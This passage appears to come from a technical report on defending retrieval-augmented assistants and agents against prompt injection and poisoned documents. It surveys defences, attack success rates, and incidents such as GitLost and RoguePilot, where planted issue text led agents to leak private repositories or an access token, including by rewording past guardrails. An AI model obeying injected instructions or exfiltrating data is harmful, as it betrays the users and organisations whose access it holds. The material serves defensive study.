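Keyword counting has the same problem. With the settings that Xiang and colleagues used for short answers, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least 20% of the answers that weren't abstentions, or in three of them, whichever is fewer. This protects correct keywords when few passages are relevant. But if only the handbook and one email produce answers, 20% of two is 0.4, so a single mention is enough and both numbers pass the filter. The model then has to choose between them without seeing the passages.

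Accuracy also falls on questions that need facts from two documents, because neither document supports the answer alone. Reading passages in small groups can help. For one model, reading passages one at a time lowered accuracy without an attack by seven percentage points, and groups of three brought it back to that of an ordinary system. But grouping also lets each hostile passage affect a larger share of the answers. Ten passages in groups of three produce four answers, so two hostile passages in different groups corrupt half of them.

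Counting passages can also give one person many votes. If an insider saves five files that contain the same false number, they count as five votes unless the code uses the source records to combine them. The code can't rely on email addresses in the same way because anyone can create more of them, so it is safer to give all outside mail a single vote.

Giving sources different weights could solve the handbook problem. If the handbook's vote counts as five and all outside mail together counts as one, the handbook wins however many emails the outsider sends. The earlier condition still applies, but to weights instead of votes: the leader's weight must exceed the runner-up's plus the weight of everything the attacker controls. An insider who can edit the handbook gets all of its weight, which is why write permission matters so much. RA-RAG combines estimated source reliability with a weighted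 vote, but Shen and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to withstand attacks.

### Choosing documents that agree

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG generates separate answers, but it uses them only to choose documents. It discards passages that give no answer, then has a second model check each pair of remaining answers for contradictions. The system then finds the largest set of documents with no contradictions among them. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one whose documents rank higher. For instance, if {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 5} tie for the largest set among five documents, the system chooses the first. The main model then reads the chosen documents together and answers normally, which keeps the detail that keyword counting loses.

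The table compares the two systems, each using GPT-4o-mini and ten retrieved documents. During an attack, one of the documents contains an embedded command. Natural Questions figures are the percentage of correct answers, and biographies are scored out of 100 by a language model.

| Test | No defence | RobustRAG (keywords) | ReliabilityRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no attack | 67 | 60 | 66 |
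| Command in the first document | 31 | 58 | 60 |
| Command in the tenth document | 41 | 59 | 65 |
| Biographies, no attack | 81 | 61 | 80 |
| Command in the tenth document | 10 | 61 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG loses almost no answer quality when there is no attack, and its advantage is clearest in longer answers. With Mistral 7B and ten documents, it raised the median response time from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. Comparing every possible set of documents is impractical when there are many, so for 50 documents the system draws 20 small samples, favouring highly ranked documents, and compares the answers from those samples.

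ReliabilityRAG's guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's because it depends on the model that detects contradictions. If that model made no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents were hostile, the system would choose exactly the honest ones. Shen and colleagues also prove that, with an imperfect detector, the chance of choosing a hostile document shrinks as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth of the documents are hostile and the detector's errors are rare and independent. With two hostile documents among ten, the theorem requires the detector to wrongly report a contradiction in fewer than 6.25% of pairs of honest answers. Their detector was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests measure something slightly different, but they don't suggest the condition is easy to meet.

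The two teams also disagree about whether rank is evidence of reliability. Xiang and colleagues ignore it because attackers can manipulate it, while Shen and colleagues use it because they have web search in mind, where search companies have fought manipulation for more than twenty years. In Shen and colleagues' test with 50 documents and Mistral 7B, the system let a hostile document through for 61% of questions when it ranked first, 12% when it ranked 25th and 1% when it ranked last. Rank is much weaker evidence in the staff assistant, which orders passages by similarity to the question. Chang and colleagues showed that an attacker can spend less than a dollar to tune a passage so that it scores highly.

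Shen and colleagues suggest that companies use other signals, such as how often staff open a document, how senior its author is and when someone last updated it. The first two would favour the handbook, but the third could favour the outsider's email, which is newer than the page it contradicts.

They tested one attack on the contradiction check, in which the hostile document supports an answer that includes both the right and the wrong option. When that document ranked first, the system chose it for 72% of questions instead of 61%, but accuracy didn't fall, because the model usually gave the correct answer from the other documents. Their proof doesn't cover a document that leads to a harmless answer when read alone but a false one when read with others. Few other defences have been tested against attackers who know how they work, though Xu and colleagues name RobustRAG and RAGShield as exceptions.

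### Tracing a bad answer and removing its source

Suppose the outsider's email gets through all of this and an employee reports the wrong number. The company can find the cause only if it kept a record of the model's input. Cui and Liu's method depends on a log of the question, the answer, the retrieved documents and the exact text that entered the prompt. The log needs the same protection as the documents because it contains copies of them.

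An investigator can then repeat the question with one passage hidden at a time. If the answer changes to the handbook's number when the email is hidden, the email was probably responsible. If the model's answers vary, the company should repeat each run a few times. Hiding single passages fails when two emails contain the same false number, because either one is enough to keep the answer wrong. Testing every pair among ten passages takes 45 more runs, so it helps to start with passages that share a source or mention the number. Looking only for the answer's wording can miss the cause, as when InceptionRAG splits a claim between two documents.

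RAGForensics, one of the four corpus defences in the survey, traces a bad answer to whole passages. *Who Taught the Lie?* scores each passage's responsibility for the answer, using signals from both the retrieval and the response. Cui and Liu look for the responsible words within a passage. Their program identifies suspicious stretches of text, then reruns the model with each one hidden and the surrounding text left in place. It needs no access to the model's internal parameters, so it can work with commercial models. In tests on two question sets, five kinds of attack and six models, they report that it finds planted text without wrongly blaming the surrounding text at a better balance than earlier methods.

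This precision matters when an attacker has changed one sentence in a useful document, because deleting the whole passage would also remove legitimate information. The company can restore the last good version of the handbook page, but it should delete the outsider's email entirely.

If the email is still in the mailbox when the company rebuilds the index, the ingestion program will read it again. The company therefore has to remove or block the original first, then delete everything the system made from it. It can use the source records to find other documents from the same sender. If the attacker used an employee's account, the company also has to change that account's password before it cleans the corpus.

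After deleting the document, someone should ask the original question again in several wordings, since a related planted document may rank just below the deleted one. The log also shows which other employees received an answer based on the email, so the company can give them the right number. This work starts only when somebody notices a problem, and users may never report a false refusal or a slanted summary.

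## Making the model ignore instructions in retrieved text

Suppose the outsider's email contains a command, has passed every filter and is third among the five passages. The answer can still be right if the model reads the command as part of the email and doesn't follow it. Protecting the corpus lowers *P(R)*, the chance that the email reaches the prompt. Developers can also lower *P(A | R)*, the chance that the model then follows the command, by presenting the text differently, training the model differently, or having a second program check the text first. These methods apply to both single-shot pipelines and agents, since both read text that strangers wrote.

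### Marking the text as data

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines et al., 2024) presents a technique that changes the prompt rather than the model. Spotlighting alters retrieved text in one of three ways to make its origin more obvious to the model while keeping its meaning. Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text. Marking repeats a symbol throughout, so that a handbook entry might reach the model as "The^help^desk^is^in^room^12". Encoding rewrites the text in a code that the model can decode. The system prompt explains how the text has been altered and tells the model not to follow instructions in it.

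An attacker who guesses the delimiter can write a fake closing delimiter into the email, so that everything after it appears to be outside the data. Code can make this harder by choosing a new random delimiter for each question. Marking leaves no single boundary to forge. Encoding changes the attacker's words completely, but it needs a model that can decode without mistakes. Hines and colleagues reported in March 2024 that spotlighting significantly reduced attack success in tests on various tasks and models.

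*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper by Google researchers, describes a version for email. Their code inserts a special token every eight characters in the sender, subject and body, and the system prompt contains a matching warning. The researchers found that the method works mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model to follow a command. This suggests that the model has more trouble recognising the command but gets little better at judging who wrote a passage. The researchers therefore expected weaker protection against attacks in some languages.

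In tests, the model could still summarise the marked emails, mostly without losing quality. The staff assistant's task is more sensitive to marking, because it has to copy a phone number and the added tokens may separate the digits. Marking also adds 500 tokens to a 4,000-character email, which is normally about 1,000 tokens long.

### Training on separate channels

*StruQ* (2024) changes the model as well as the prompt. The developer's program sends a "structured query", with the instruction in one part and the data in another. A front end joins the two with reserved separators and deletes any copies of those separators from the data, so retrieved text can't contain a forged boundary.

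The separators have no meaning to a model until it is trained to use them. StruQ starts with a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions and trains it on examples in the two-part format. Some examples have an extra instruction in the data part, and the correct response ignores it, so the model is trained to follow instructions only from the other part.

StruQ comes closer than the other methods to a database's parameterised queries, but its model has only a strong learned tendency to keep instructions and data separate. The results from February 2024 reflect this. The trained models were secure against a wide range of attacks written by people, including some adapted to the defence. Training also improved security against attacks optimised by a program, but didn't make the models secure against them. The models remained almost as useful as before.

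### Training a preference for the right instruction

*SecAlign* (2024) replaced StruQ's single correct response with a pair of responses, one to prefer and one to reject. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) describes a refined method that builds each training example from two ordinary ones.

A training example could combine a question about password resets, with the handbook page as its data, and an unrelated request to translate a sentence. A program inserts the translation request at a random position in the page, using one of several attack styles. The question and the altered page form the prompt, *x*. The program then gives the original model each task separately, without the attack. The model's answer about passwords becomes the preferred response, *y<sub>w</sub>*, and its translation becomes the rejected response, *y<sub>l</sub>*. Training makes *y<sub>w</sub>* more likely and *y<sub>l</sub>* less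 likely in response to *x*.

The training objective is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write *π<sub>θ</sub>* for the model in training, *π*<sub>ref</sub> for a frozen copy of the original, and *σ* for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)
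$$

The first fraction measures how much more likely the preferred response has become since training began, and the second measures the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as the first grows relative to the second. The constant *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. At the start, both fractions are 1, the bracket is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the password answer and cuts that of the translation to a tenth. The bracket becomes log 20, about 3.0, and with *β* = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.55.

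Two details of the training recipe limit side effects. The program varies the position of the planted request, because a model that always saw it last could learn to ignore the end of every document. The model also writes its own preferred responses, because training on responses from another model or a person would also teach it that writer's style. According to *Meta-SecAlign*, both choices significantly improve the balance between usefulness and security, and the trained model needs no extra computation to answer.

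A company that uses a model through an API usually can't retrain it this way, so the company depends on the developer's training.

### Ranking whose instructions count

Real prompts contain instructions from several people. An instruction hierarchy ranks them, with the system's and developer's rules above the user's requests, and gives text from third parties no authority of its own. If a user asks the model to break the developer's rule, the model should still follow the rule. If an email contains an instruction to do something the user didn't ask for, the model should ignore it.

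OpenAI tests the two kinds of conflict separately with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the results that OpenAI published in August for GPT-5.6 Sol, then its leading model. About 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, the rates for the newer model were 0.01% and 0.21%. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, though, so these lower rates may partly reflect practice against similar attacks.

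A hierarchy works only if the software gives each piece of text the right rank. The simplest single-shot pipelines paste the question and the retrieved passages into one user message. The outsider's email then gets the same rank as the employee's question, and only delimiters and wording distinguish the two. Developers should use a separate place for retrieved documents or tool results where the model's interface offers one. The same problem occurs when users paste an email into the chat themselves. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text in user messages among the situations that call for different prompting from the previous model. In SearchLeak, the whole attack arrived as the user's own query, so a model that followed the hierarchy perfectly would still have carried it out.

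### Checking the text with a separate detector

A detector is a second program, often a small language model, that reads each retrieved passage and estimates whether it contains an injected command. If the detector flags a passage, the application can remove it, warn the user or stop. A company can add a detector to a model that it rents and can't retrain.

False alarms limit how strict the detector can be. Suppose the assistant retrieves 50,000 passages in a month and 100 of them contain commands. A detector that catches 95% of the commands and wrongly flags 1% of clean passages will flag 95 hostile passages and 499 harmless ones, so 84% of its alarms are false. The IT handbook is especially likely to trigger false alarms because it consists largely of instructions to the reader. If the assistant drops the only page that explains password resets, it can't answer questions about them. A looser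 threshold lets more commands through, particularly those worded like a request to a colleague, as EchoLeak's email was.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports attack success rates with and without the company's prompt injection probes, which are detectors that inspect the results of a tool call before the model acts on them. On a coding agent, the probes cut successful attacks from 0.56% of attempts to 0.18% for Opus 5, and from 7.03% to 2.09% for the older Opus 4.8. They did less for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the rate for Opus 4.8 fell from 7.14% to 5.11%. The same kind of detector may therefore stop about 70% of otherwise successful attacks in one setting and less than 30% in another.

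### When the attacker knows the defence

Many defences look best in the paper that introduces them, because their inventors usually test them against known attacks and report how few succeed. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attempts that fail. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr and colleagues tested published defences with stronger, adaptive attacks and got past defences against both prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to make a model break its rules).

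A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who adapts to it. Anthropic cites that paper when it warns that fixed datasets can give a false sense of security. It has also stopped reporting one older benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the test no longer distinguished them. Defences that fail against adaptive attacks can still be useful. An attacker who sends the same email to thousands of companies may never tune it to any of them, and a defence that stops only known attacks will still stop that email if it uses one.

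Anthropic points out that its own adaptive tests favour the attacker, who can practise on the test scenarios and try many times. Real attackers seldom know exactly how a company has set up its assistant, and repeated attempts may expose them. This is true of the outside author in the company example, but less so of the insider, who can question the assistant herself and see how it responds to a document she has saved.

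### What developers reported in 2026

Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (October 2026) reports the most recent result, for Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model of the kind a company might choose for answering staff questions. The model roughly matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer-use tests. It was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on a separate benchmark from Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems by attacking them. Most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen.

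Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes, but that it is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some settings. In coding and computer-use tests, Opus 5.5 also refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared, so a model that gets better at ignoring injected instructions doesn't necessarily get better at refusing harmful requests from its user.

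The Gray Swan benchmark grew out of a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Their team included staff from Gray Swan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. For the benchmark, people looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios where an agent could leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or spend money. Anthropic ran 1,130 of those attacks against Opus 5. An attacker with 15 attempts at a scenario succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%.

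Opus 5's 2.0% was the lowest rate in that comparison. Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, failed 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 20.0% of the time. But the organisers had selected attacks that worked on many of the models in the competition, and nobody tuned them to Opus 5. The 2.0% therefore measures resistance to strong existing attacks, which is an easier test than resisting people who are targeting Opus 5 specifically. Anthropic was still setting up a public bounty for attacks tailored to Opus 5 when it published the card.

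OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra failed 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0%. OpenAI used a larger Gray Swan set of 1,810 attacks, including some from April 2026. Sol failed 20.0% of the time in Anthropic's test, so the two sets aren't equally hard, and Astra's 8.5% shouldn't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's in OpenAI's test, and Opus 5's was a tenth of Sol's in Anthropic's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, but only if the newer attacks affect all models in similar proportion. Astra also had its safeguards switched on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without its extra ones.

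### Why repeated attempts don't simply multiply

It is tempting to turn a rate for one attempt into a rate for many. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$
1-(1-p)^n
$$

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) provides a test of this formula. According to VentureBeat, a single attack on the model in a computer-use setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Starting from the 17.8% rate, the formula gives 79% after only eight attempts, and the chance that all 200 fail would be about one in 10<sup>17</sup>.

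Other published rates are also lower than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives Gray Swan's results for an earlier model at one, 10 and 100 attempts.

| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
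| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan (2026) | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan (2026) | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The formula overshoots because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*, let *S* be the number of scenarios, and let *p̄* be the average chance. Even if attempts within a scenario are independent,

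$$
\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\Big(1-(1-p_i)^n\Big)\;\le\;1-(1-\bar p)^n
$$

For more than one attempt, the two sides are equal only when every scenario is equally hard. Extra attempts add nothing in a scenario where the attacker has already succeeded, and little where *p<sub>i</sub>* is close to zero. The Opus 4.6 figures look like an example. Anthropic's July test of computer use had 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%, while eight out of 14 is 57.1%. If the February test also had 14, the attacker eventually succeeded in 11 scenarios and failed in all 200 attempts at each of the other three.

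The Opus 5 results are similarly uneven. About 15 of 2,800 computer-use attacks succeeded, an average of 0.54%, but all of them were in one scenario. Attacks succeeded roughly 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the other 13.

For coding, Anthropic also reports that only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but that at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%). The per-attempt rate is relevant to a company that blocks an attacker after one failure, and the per-scenario rate to one whose attacker can keep sending emails.

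### Comparing coding, browser and computer-use scores

VentureBeat also contrasts the 17.8% for computer use with a coding test of Opus 4.6 in which all 200 attempts failed, and describes this as the same attack moved to another environment. The tests differ in many other ways, so the contrast doesn't show that control of a screen makes a model easier to trick. These details are for Opus 5 with extended thinking, a setting in which the model generates reasoning before it acts.

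| | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Automated, tuned on earlier models | Automated, tuned on the test scenarios | Professional human testers |
| Scenarios | 40 | 14 | 129 |
| Attempts per scenario | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Successful attempts | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Scenarios with a success | 13 | 1 | 11 |
| Successful attempts with safeguards | 0.18% | 0.25% | 0% |

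The browser agent failed on a larger share of attempts, but it faced human-designed attacks, and Anthropic chose environments in which the model was certain to see them. The safeguards also differed, since the coding and computer-use tests added only the probes, while the browser test added "auto mode", which combines probes with a program that blocks dangerous actions. These numbers therefore don't measure how much of the difference comes from what the agent can do. Measuring that would take an experiment that keeps the attacker, documents and number of attempts the same and changes only the tools.

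Even the models' ranking depends on the test. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 failed on 0.45% of coding attempts, slightly fewer than Opus 5, but on 29.7% of browser attempts. Sonnet 5 failed on 0.93% of browser attempts and 2.25% of computer-use attempts.

None of the three settings resembles the staff assistant. In Gray Swan's scenarios, an attack succeeds only if the agent takes a seriously harmful action, such as sending out private data, but the outsider may only want the assistant to recommend her phone number. A model that refuses to delete files might still follow a planted instruction about how to word an answer, because the request doesn't look dangerous. A company with a single-shot pipeline therefore can't assume that its own risk is 2.0%. It could get a better estimate by planting harmless test instructions in a copy of its own corpus and counting how often the assistant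 follows them.

### Why a low rate is not a guarantee

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the zero in the last column, but also noted that OpenAI had conceded in December that the problem may never be fully solved. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each scenario fails with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 129 independent scenarios is (1 − *p*)<sup>129</sup>. This is 5% when *p* is about 2.3%, so the result rules out rates above about 2.3% with 95% confidence. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would lower that limit to 0.23%, but the ten attempts at each scenario aren't independent.

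That limit also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. Such rates are measured on a sample of attacks, but a real attacker searches for one that works and can then reuse it, so her attacks may succeed more often than the measured rate.

If assistants at many companies read an attacker's email 10,000 times in situations like those in the Gray Swan test, a success rate of 0.2% means 20 expected successes, even if the attempts aren't independent. Depending on what the assistants can do, those could be 20 odd answers or 20 thefts, so some designs assume that the model will sometimes fail.

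### The false number still gets through

None of these methods stops the outsider's other email, because it only gives a wrong phone number for the help desk and contains no instruction to detect or ignore.

Preference training may even help the attacker here. In *Meta-SecAlign*'s recipe, the preferred response is the model's answer to the user's question based on the supplied data, so the model learns to ignore the translation request but use the rest of the page. If that data contains a false number, the preferred response will repeat it.

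An attacker can choose whichever approach works better. If planted commands succeed with probability *p<sub>c</sub>* and planted falsehoods with probability *p<sub>f</sub>*, her best chance is

$$
\max(p_c,\;p_f)
$$

Suppose both start at 60%. Cutting *p<sub>c</sub>* to 0.2% leaves her chance of getting the wrong number into an answer at 60%. The training is still worth having because it nearly always stops attacks that require a command, such as making the model put salaries in an image address.

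Some sentences fall between instructions and information. An email might state that IT replaced the handbook's number on Monday. This doesn't tell the model to do anything, but a model that believes it will discard the correct handbook page. Training a model to reject every such claim from outside would also make it reject a supplier's genuine notice that a delivery has moved to Thursday.

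## What changes when the system can act

Until now, the staff assistant could only produce text, so the outsider's email could at worst spoil an answer, as long as no program contacted an outside server because of that answer. If the company makes the assistant an agent by giving its model tools, the email can also cause actions that no employee asked for.

### Adding abilities one at a time

| Ability | What one obeyed instruction can cause | Does a person see it first? | Can the company undo it? |
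|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | A false, slanted or missing answer | Yes, though the reader may not recognise the error | Yes, until somebody acts on it |
| Further searches of company files | Private files enter the prompt when the question had nothing to do with them | Usually not | Yes, if the session ends before anything leaves |
| Opening web addresses | Private text leaves in the address, and new instructions come back | Usually not | No |
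| Writing files | False or altered documents, which other programs may read | Rarely | Often, if the company keeps old versions |
| Sending email | Private data leaves, or colleagues receive fraud from an address they trust | Only if the employee approves each message | No |
| Running code | Whatever the code's files, passwords and network access allow | Usually not | Only for changes to files with a backup |

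Letting the model search a second time adds risk, even though a search changes nothing. In the single-shot pipeline, the outsider's email about managers' pay worked only because an HR manager asked about pay, which put the salaries and the email in the same prompt. If the model can search again, the outsider no longer needs that coincidence, because her email can match a question about passwords and tell the model to look up salaries next. With a permission filter in place, this attack still yields a lot in the HR manager's session, though little in the trainee's.

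Searching the web also sends data out. The query goes to whoever runs the search service, so a model that puts a salary in its query discloses it to that firm. An attacker learns the salary only if she can read the queries, for example because the assistant is searching a specialist site that she runs. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) counts web search as an "action tool", along with sending email and deleting files, and treats an attack as successful if the attacker's chosen text appears in the query.

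Opening a web address is riskier, because the outsider can supply an address on her own server. The request carries data the same way the image request in EchoLeak did, but the assistant's software sends it directly, so no chat window has to display anything. The page that comes back can contain further instructions based on what the outsider has just learned. Searching and browsing tools can leak the company's data even though they don't change its files and developers often describe them as "read-only".

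A change to a file is easier to undo than a sent email, because the company can restore an old version, but a person or program may read the file before that happens. If the assistant saves an outsider's words to the shared drive, the ingestion program may index them the next night as an internal document, so any limit on outside material would not apply to them.

Email reaches other people immediately, and recipients have good reason to trust a message from a colleague's real address. An employee who approves every message can stop a bad one, but only if she reads it. Running code can combine these abilities, since a short program can search files, change them and contact a server. How much damage the program does depends on the environment the company runs it in, and ChatMate showed that such an environment can have vulnerabilities.

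### Putting a price on one obeyed instruction

The formula for a successful attack needs one more factor when the system can act. Write *R* for the event that hostile text reaches the prompt, *O* for the event that the model obeys it, and *L(G)* for the average loss from one obeyed instruction when the system has the set of permissions *G*. Then, for each task,

$$
\text{expected harm}=P(R)\times P(O\mid R)\times L(G)
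$$

Suppose the assistant handles 10,000 requests a month, a hostile email ends up in 1% of the prompts, and the model follows the email's instructions in 0.2% of those cases. The company can expect this to happen 0.2 times a month, or once every five months. If the instructions can only spoil an answer, and correcting it takes $50 of staff time, the expected harm is $10 a month. If the assistant can email every contact, and a fraud sent that way costs $100,000, the expected harm is $20,000 a month. To reduce that to $10 by training alone, the developer would have to cut the rate at which the model follows such instructions from 0.2% to 0.0001%.

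A more resistant model therefore doesn't always make a system safer. A company that trusts the new model more may give it more permissions, and *L(G)* can rise by more than the obedience rate falls.

A company that could survive twenty losses of $5,000 but not one of $100,000 has to consider the largest possible loss as well as the expected one, and an attacker who knows the permissions will aim for the largest. The three factors are also not independent. Letting the model search repeatedly raises the potential loss, and it also raises *P(R)* because the model reads more.

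Permissions can also do more damage together than the sum of what each could do alone. An assistant that can read the payroll but has no way to send anything out can't give salaries to an outsider. One that can open any web address but reads nothing private has no salaries to send. With both permissions,

$$
L(\{\text{read},\text{send}\})>L(\{\text{read}\})+L(\{\text{send}\})
$$

Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. A manager who reviews each new tool separately can approve all three without noticing that together they let an attacker steal private data.

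### Borrowed authority on GitHub

Several clear examples come from GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which may be public or private. In a public repository, strangers can report bugs or ask for features by opening an "issue", so an agent that handles issues has to read what strangers write.

Willison describes an exploit that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner found in 2025 in GitHub's official connector for language models. They placed an issue in a public repository, and an agent that read it collected private information about its user and disclosed it. The agent could open private repositories that an outsider couldn't, because it was using the user's access.

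GitLost, which the security company Noma disclosed in July 2026, worked in a similar way on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a newer product that runs an agent automatically when something happens in a repository. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), Noma's test workflow started when GitHub's automation assigned an issue, could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and posted its reply as a comment. The researchers opened an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive. The agent fetched a private repository's README, the file that describes the project, and posted its contents in a public comment.

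No person approved the comment. The organisation could delete it afterwards, but not any copies others had made. A small change of wording got past GitHub's guardrails against this kind of disclosure. Levi, in *GitLost*, stresses that the attacker needed no login, only a public repository belonging to the same organisation. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, he says GitLost changed what an agent did with its permissions, whereas earlier injections mainly changed what a model said.

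Noma sells protection for agents, so it has an interest in making the flaw sound serious, and its demonstration retrieved only a README. But the agent did have permissions that would have let it read more. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that no change to the code would fix the flaw and that GitHub hadn't published the warning Noma had proposed about sharing access between repositories.

RoguePilot, a flaw from earlier in 2026, gave the attacker control of a repository as well as access to information. It affected Codespaces, GitHub's online programming environment, where the Copilot assistant can edit files and run commands. When a developer opened a Codespace from an issue, Copilot automatically received the issue's text as its first prompt. Orca Security, which found the flaw, hid instructions in that text that the developer wouldn't see on the page.

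The instructions led Copilot to fetch a proposed code change that the attacker had prepared. The change contained a link to a file outside the project folder. That file held the environment's access token, a credential that usually lets the holder read and change the repository. Copilot's guardrails limited its file tools to the project folder but didn't check where links led. Copilot then created a file containing a web address with the token in it. The editor automatically requested that address to check the file's format, and so sent the token to the attacker's server.

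In the last step, Copilot wrote a file inside the folder where it was allowed to write, and another program made the outgoing request. A company that classed this agent as able to write files but not to contact the internet would have been wrong. The Hacker News reported in February 2026 that Microsoft had patched the flaw. The patch couldn't undo any earlier theft of a token, and someone who had used a stolen token to change the code could have affected everyone who ran it.

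These agents were confused deputies, like Hardy's compiler. In a retrieval-only system, the borrowed authority is only the right to read. An agent can also change things, and it may have more permission to do so than its task needs. *GitInject* (2026) describes agents that run in automated build and test systems. They inherit a repository token from their job, can execute commands on the machine and can sometimes start other jobs. If such an agent obeys a stranger's comment, the stranger could therefore trigger actions that the agent has no tool for.

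### Reading more, and being told what to read

A single-shot pipeline reads five passages, while an agent that repairs a program or plans a trip may read hundreds of files, messages and pages. The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, also gives the chance of at least one failure in *n* independent texts, where *p* is now the chance that a text contains a hostile instruction and the model obeys it. For example, if one text in 100 is hostile and the model obeys one hostile text in ten, *p* is 0.1%. The chance of at least one failure is then 0.5% for five passages and 18% for 200 texts.

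The texts an agent reads are seldom independent, since many may come from the same website or respond to the same search. But dependence can change the result only within limits. If every text has the same *p*, then

$$
p\;\le\;P(\text{at least one failure})\;\le\;np
$$

The chance of at least one failure in 200 texts is therefore between 0.1%, if the failures always happen together, and 20%, if no two ever do. The expected number of failures is *np*, or 0.2 per task, however the failures are correlated.

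An attack's chance of success may also depend on where the planted text appears in the task. Rashidi's small preprint tested this with 20 office tasks, each calling for three tool calls, and planted a command in the result of one call at a time. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, carried out the attacker's action in 60% of tasks when the command was in the first result, 20% when it was in the second and 10% when it was in the third. It never did so for commands in a fourth or fifth result.

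The model obeyed the command less often in later results mainly because it had usually finished before reaching it, not because it had become much more careful. With the command in the second result, GPT-4o-mini stopped too early to see it in 13 of the 20 tasks, obeyed it in four and resisted it in three. When it did see the command, it obeyed in 12 of 18 tasks in the first position, four of seven in the second and two of seven in the third. These samples are too small to show whether position matters once the model has read the command. But because the model often stops early, *n* should count the texts an agent actually reads, not all those it could have read. Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed none of the commands, in part because it often answered without calling a tool.

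An attacker can also influence *n*. If the model obeys an instruction to open a certain page, the attacker has chosen the next text it reads, and that page can lead to another. These later exposures are far more dangerous than a random page. An attacker who starts from a weak position, such as a single sentence in an email, may need only one success to gain a long conversation with the agent, as happened with ChatMate. A single-shot pipeline doesn't search again after the model reads an injected command, so the command can't redirect later searches.

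### Attacks on complete systems

After their retrieval tests, Chang and colleagues measured how often the model in a complete system obeyed the text that the search had found.

For retrieval-only systems, they reused the planted command from those tests, a command telling the model to answer "Yes" to everything. They tried it on open models of up to 32 billion parameters and left out questions the model already answered "Yes". They describe the success rate as often close to 100%, but the values they plot range from 10% to 100%, depending on the model and the collection, and average about 65%. Larger models weren't safer. Models with extra training to follow instructions were generally easier to hijack, probably because the planted command is an instruction too.

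To test agents, they used the mailbox of an Enron employee and ten questions that the employee might often ask. The agent could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run Python code. The researchers planted one email per question and ran each test five times, so each rate comes from about 50 runs. To get the email retrieved, they copied the question into it, added a tuned prefix, or did both. The ranges in the table cover all three methods.

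| What happened | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
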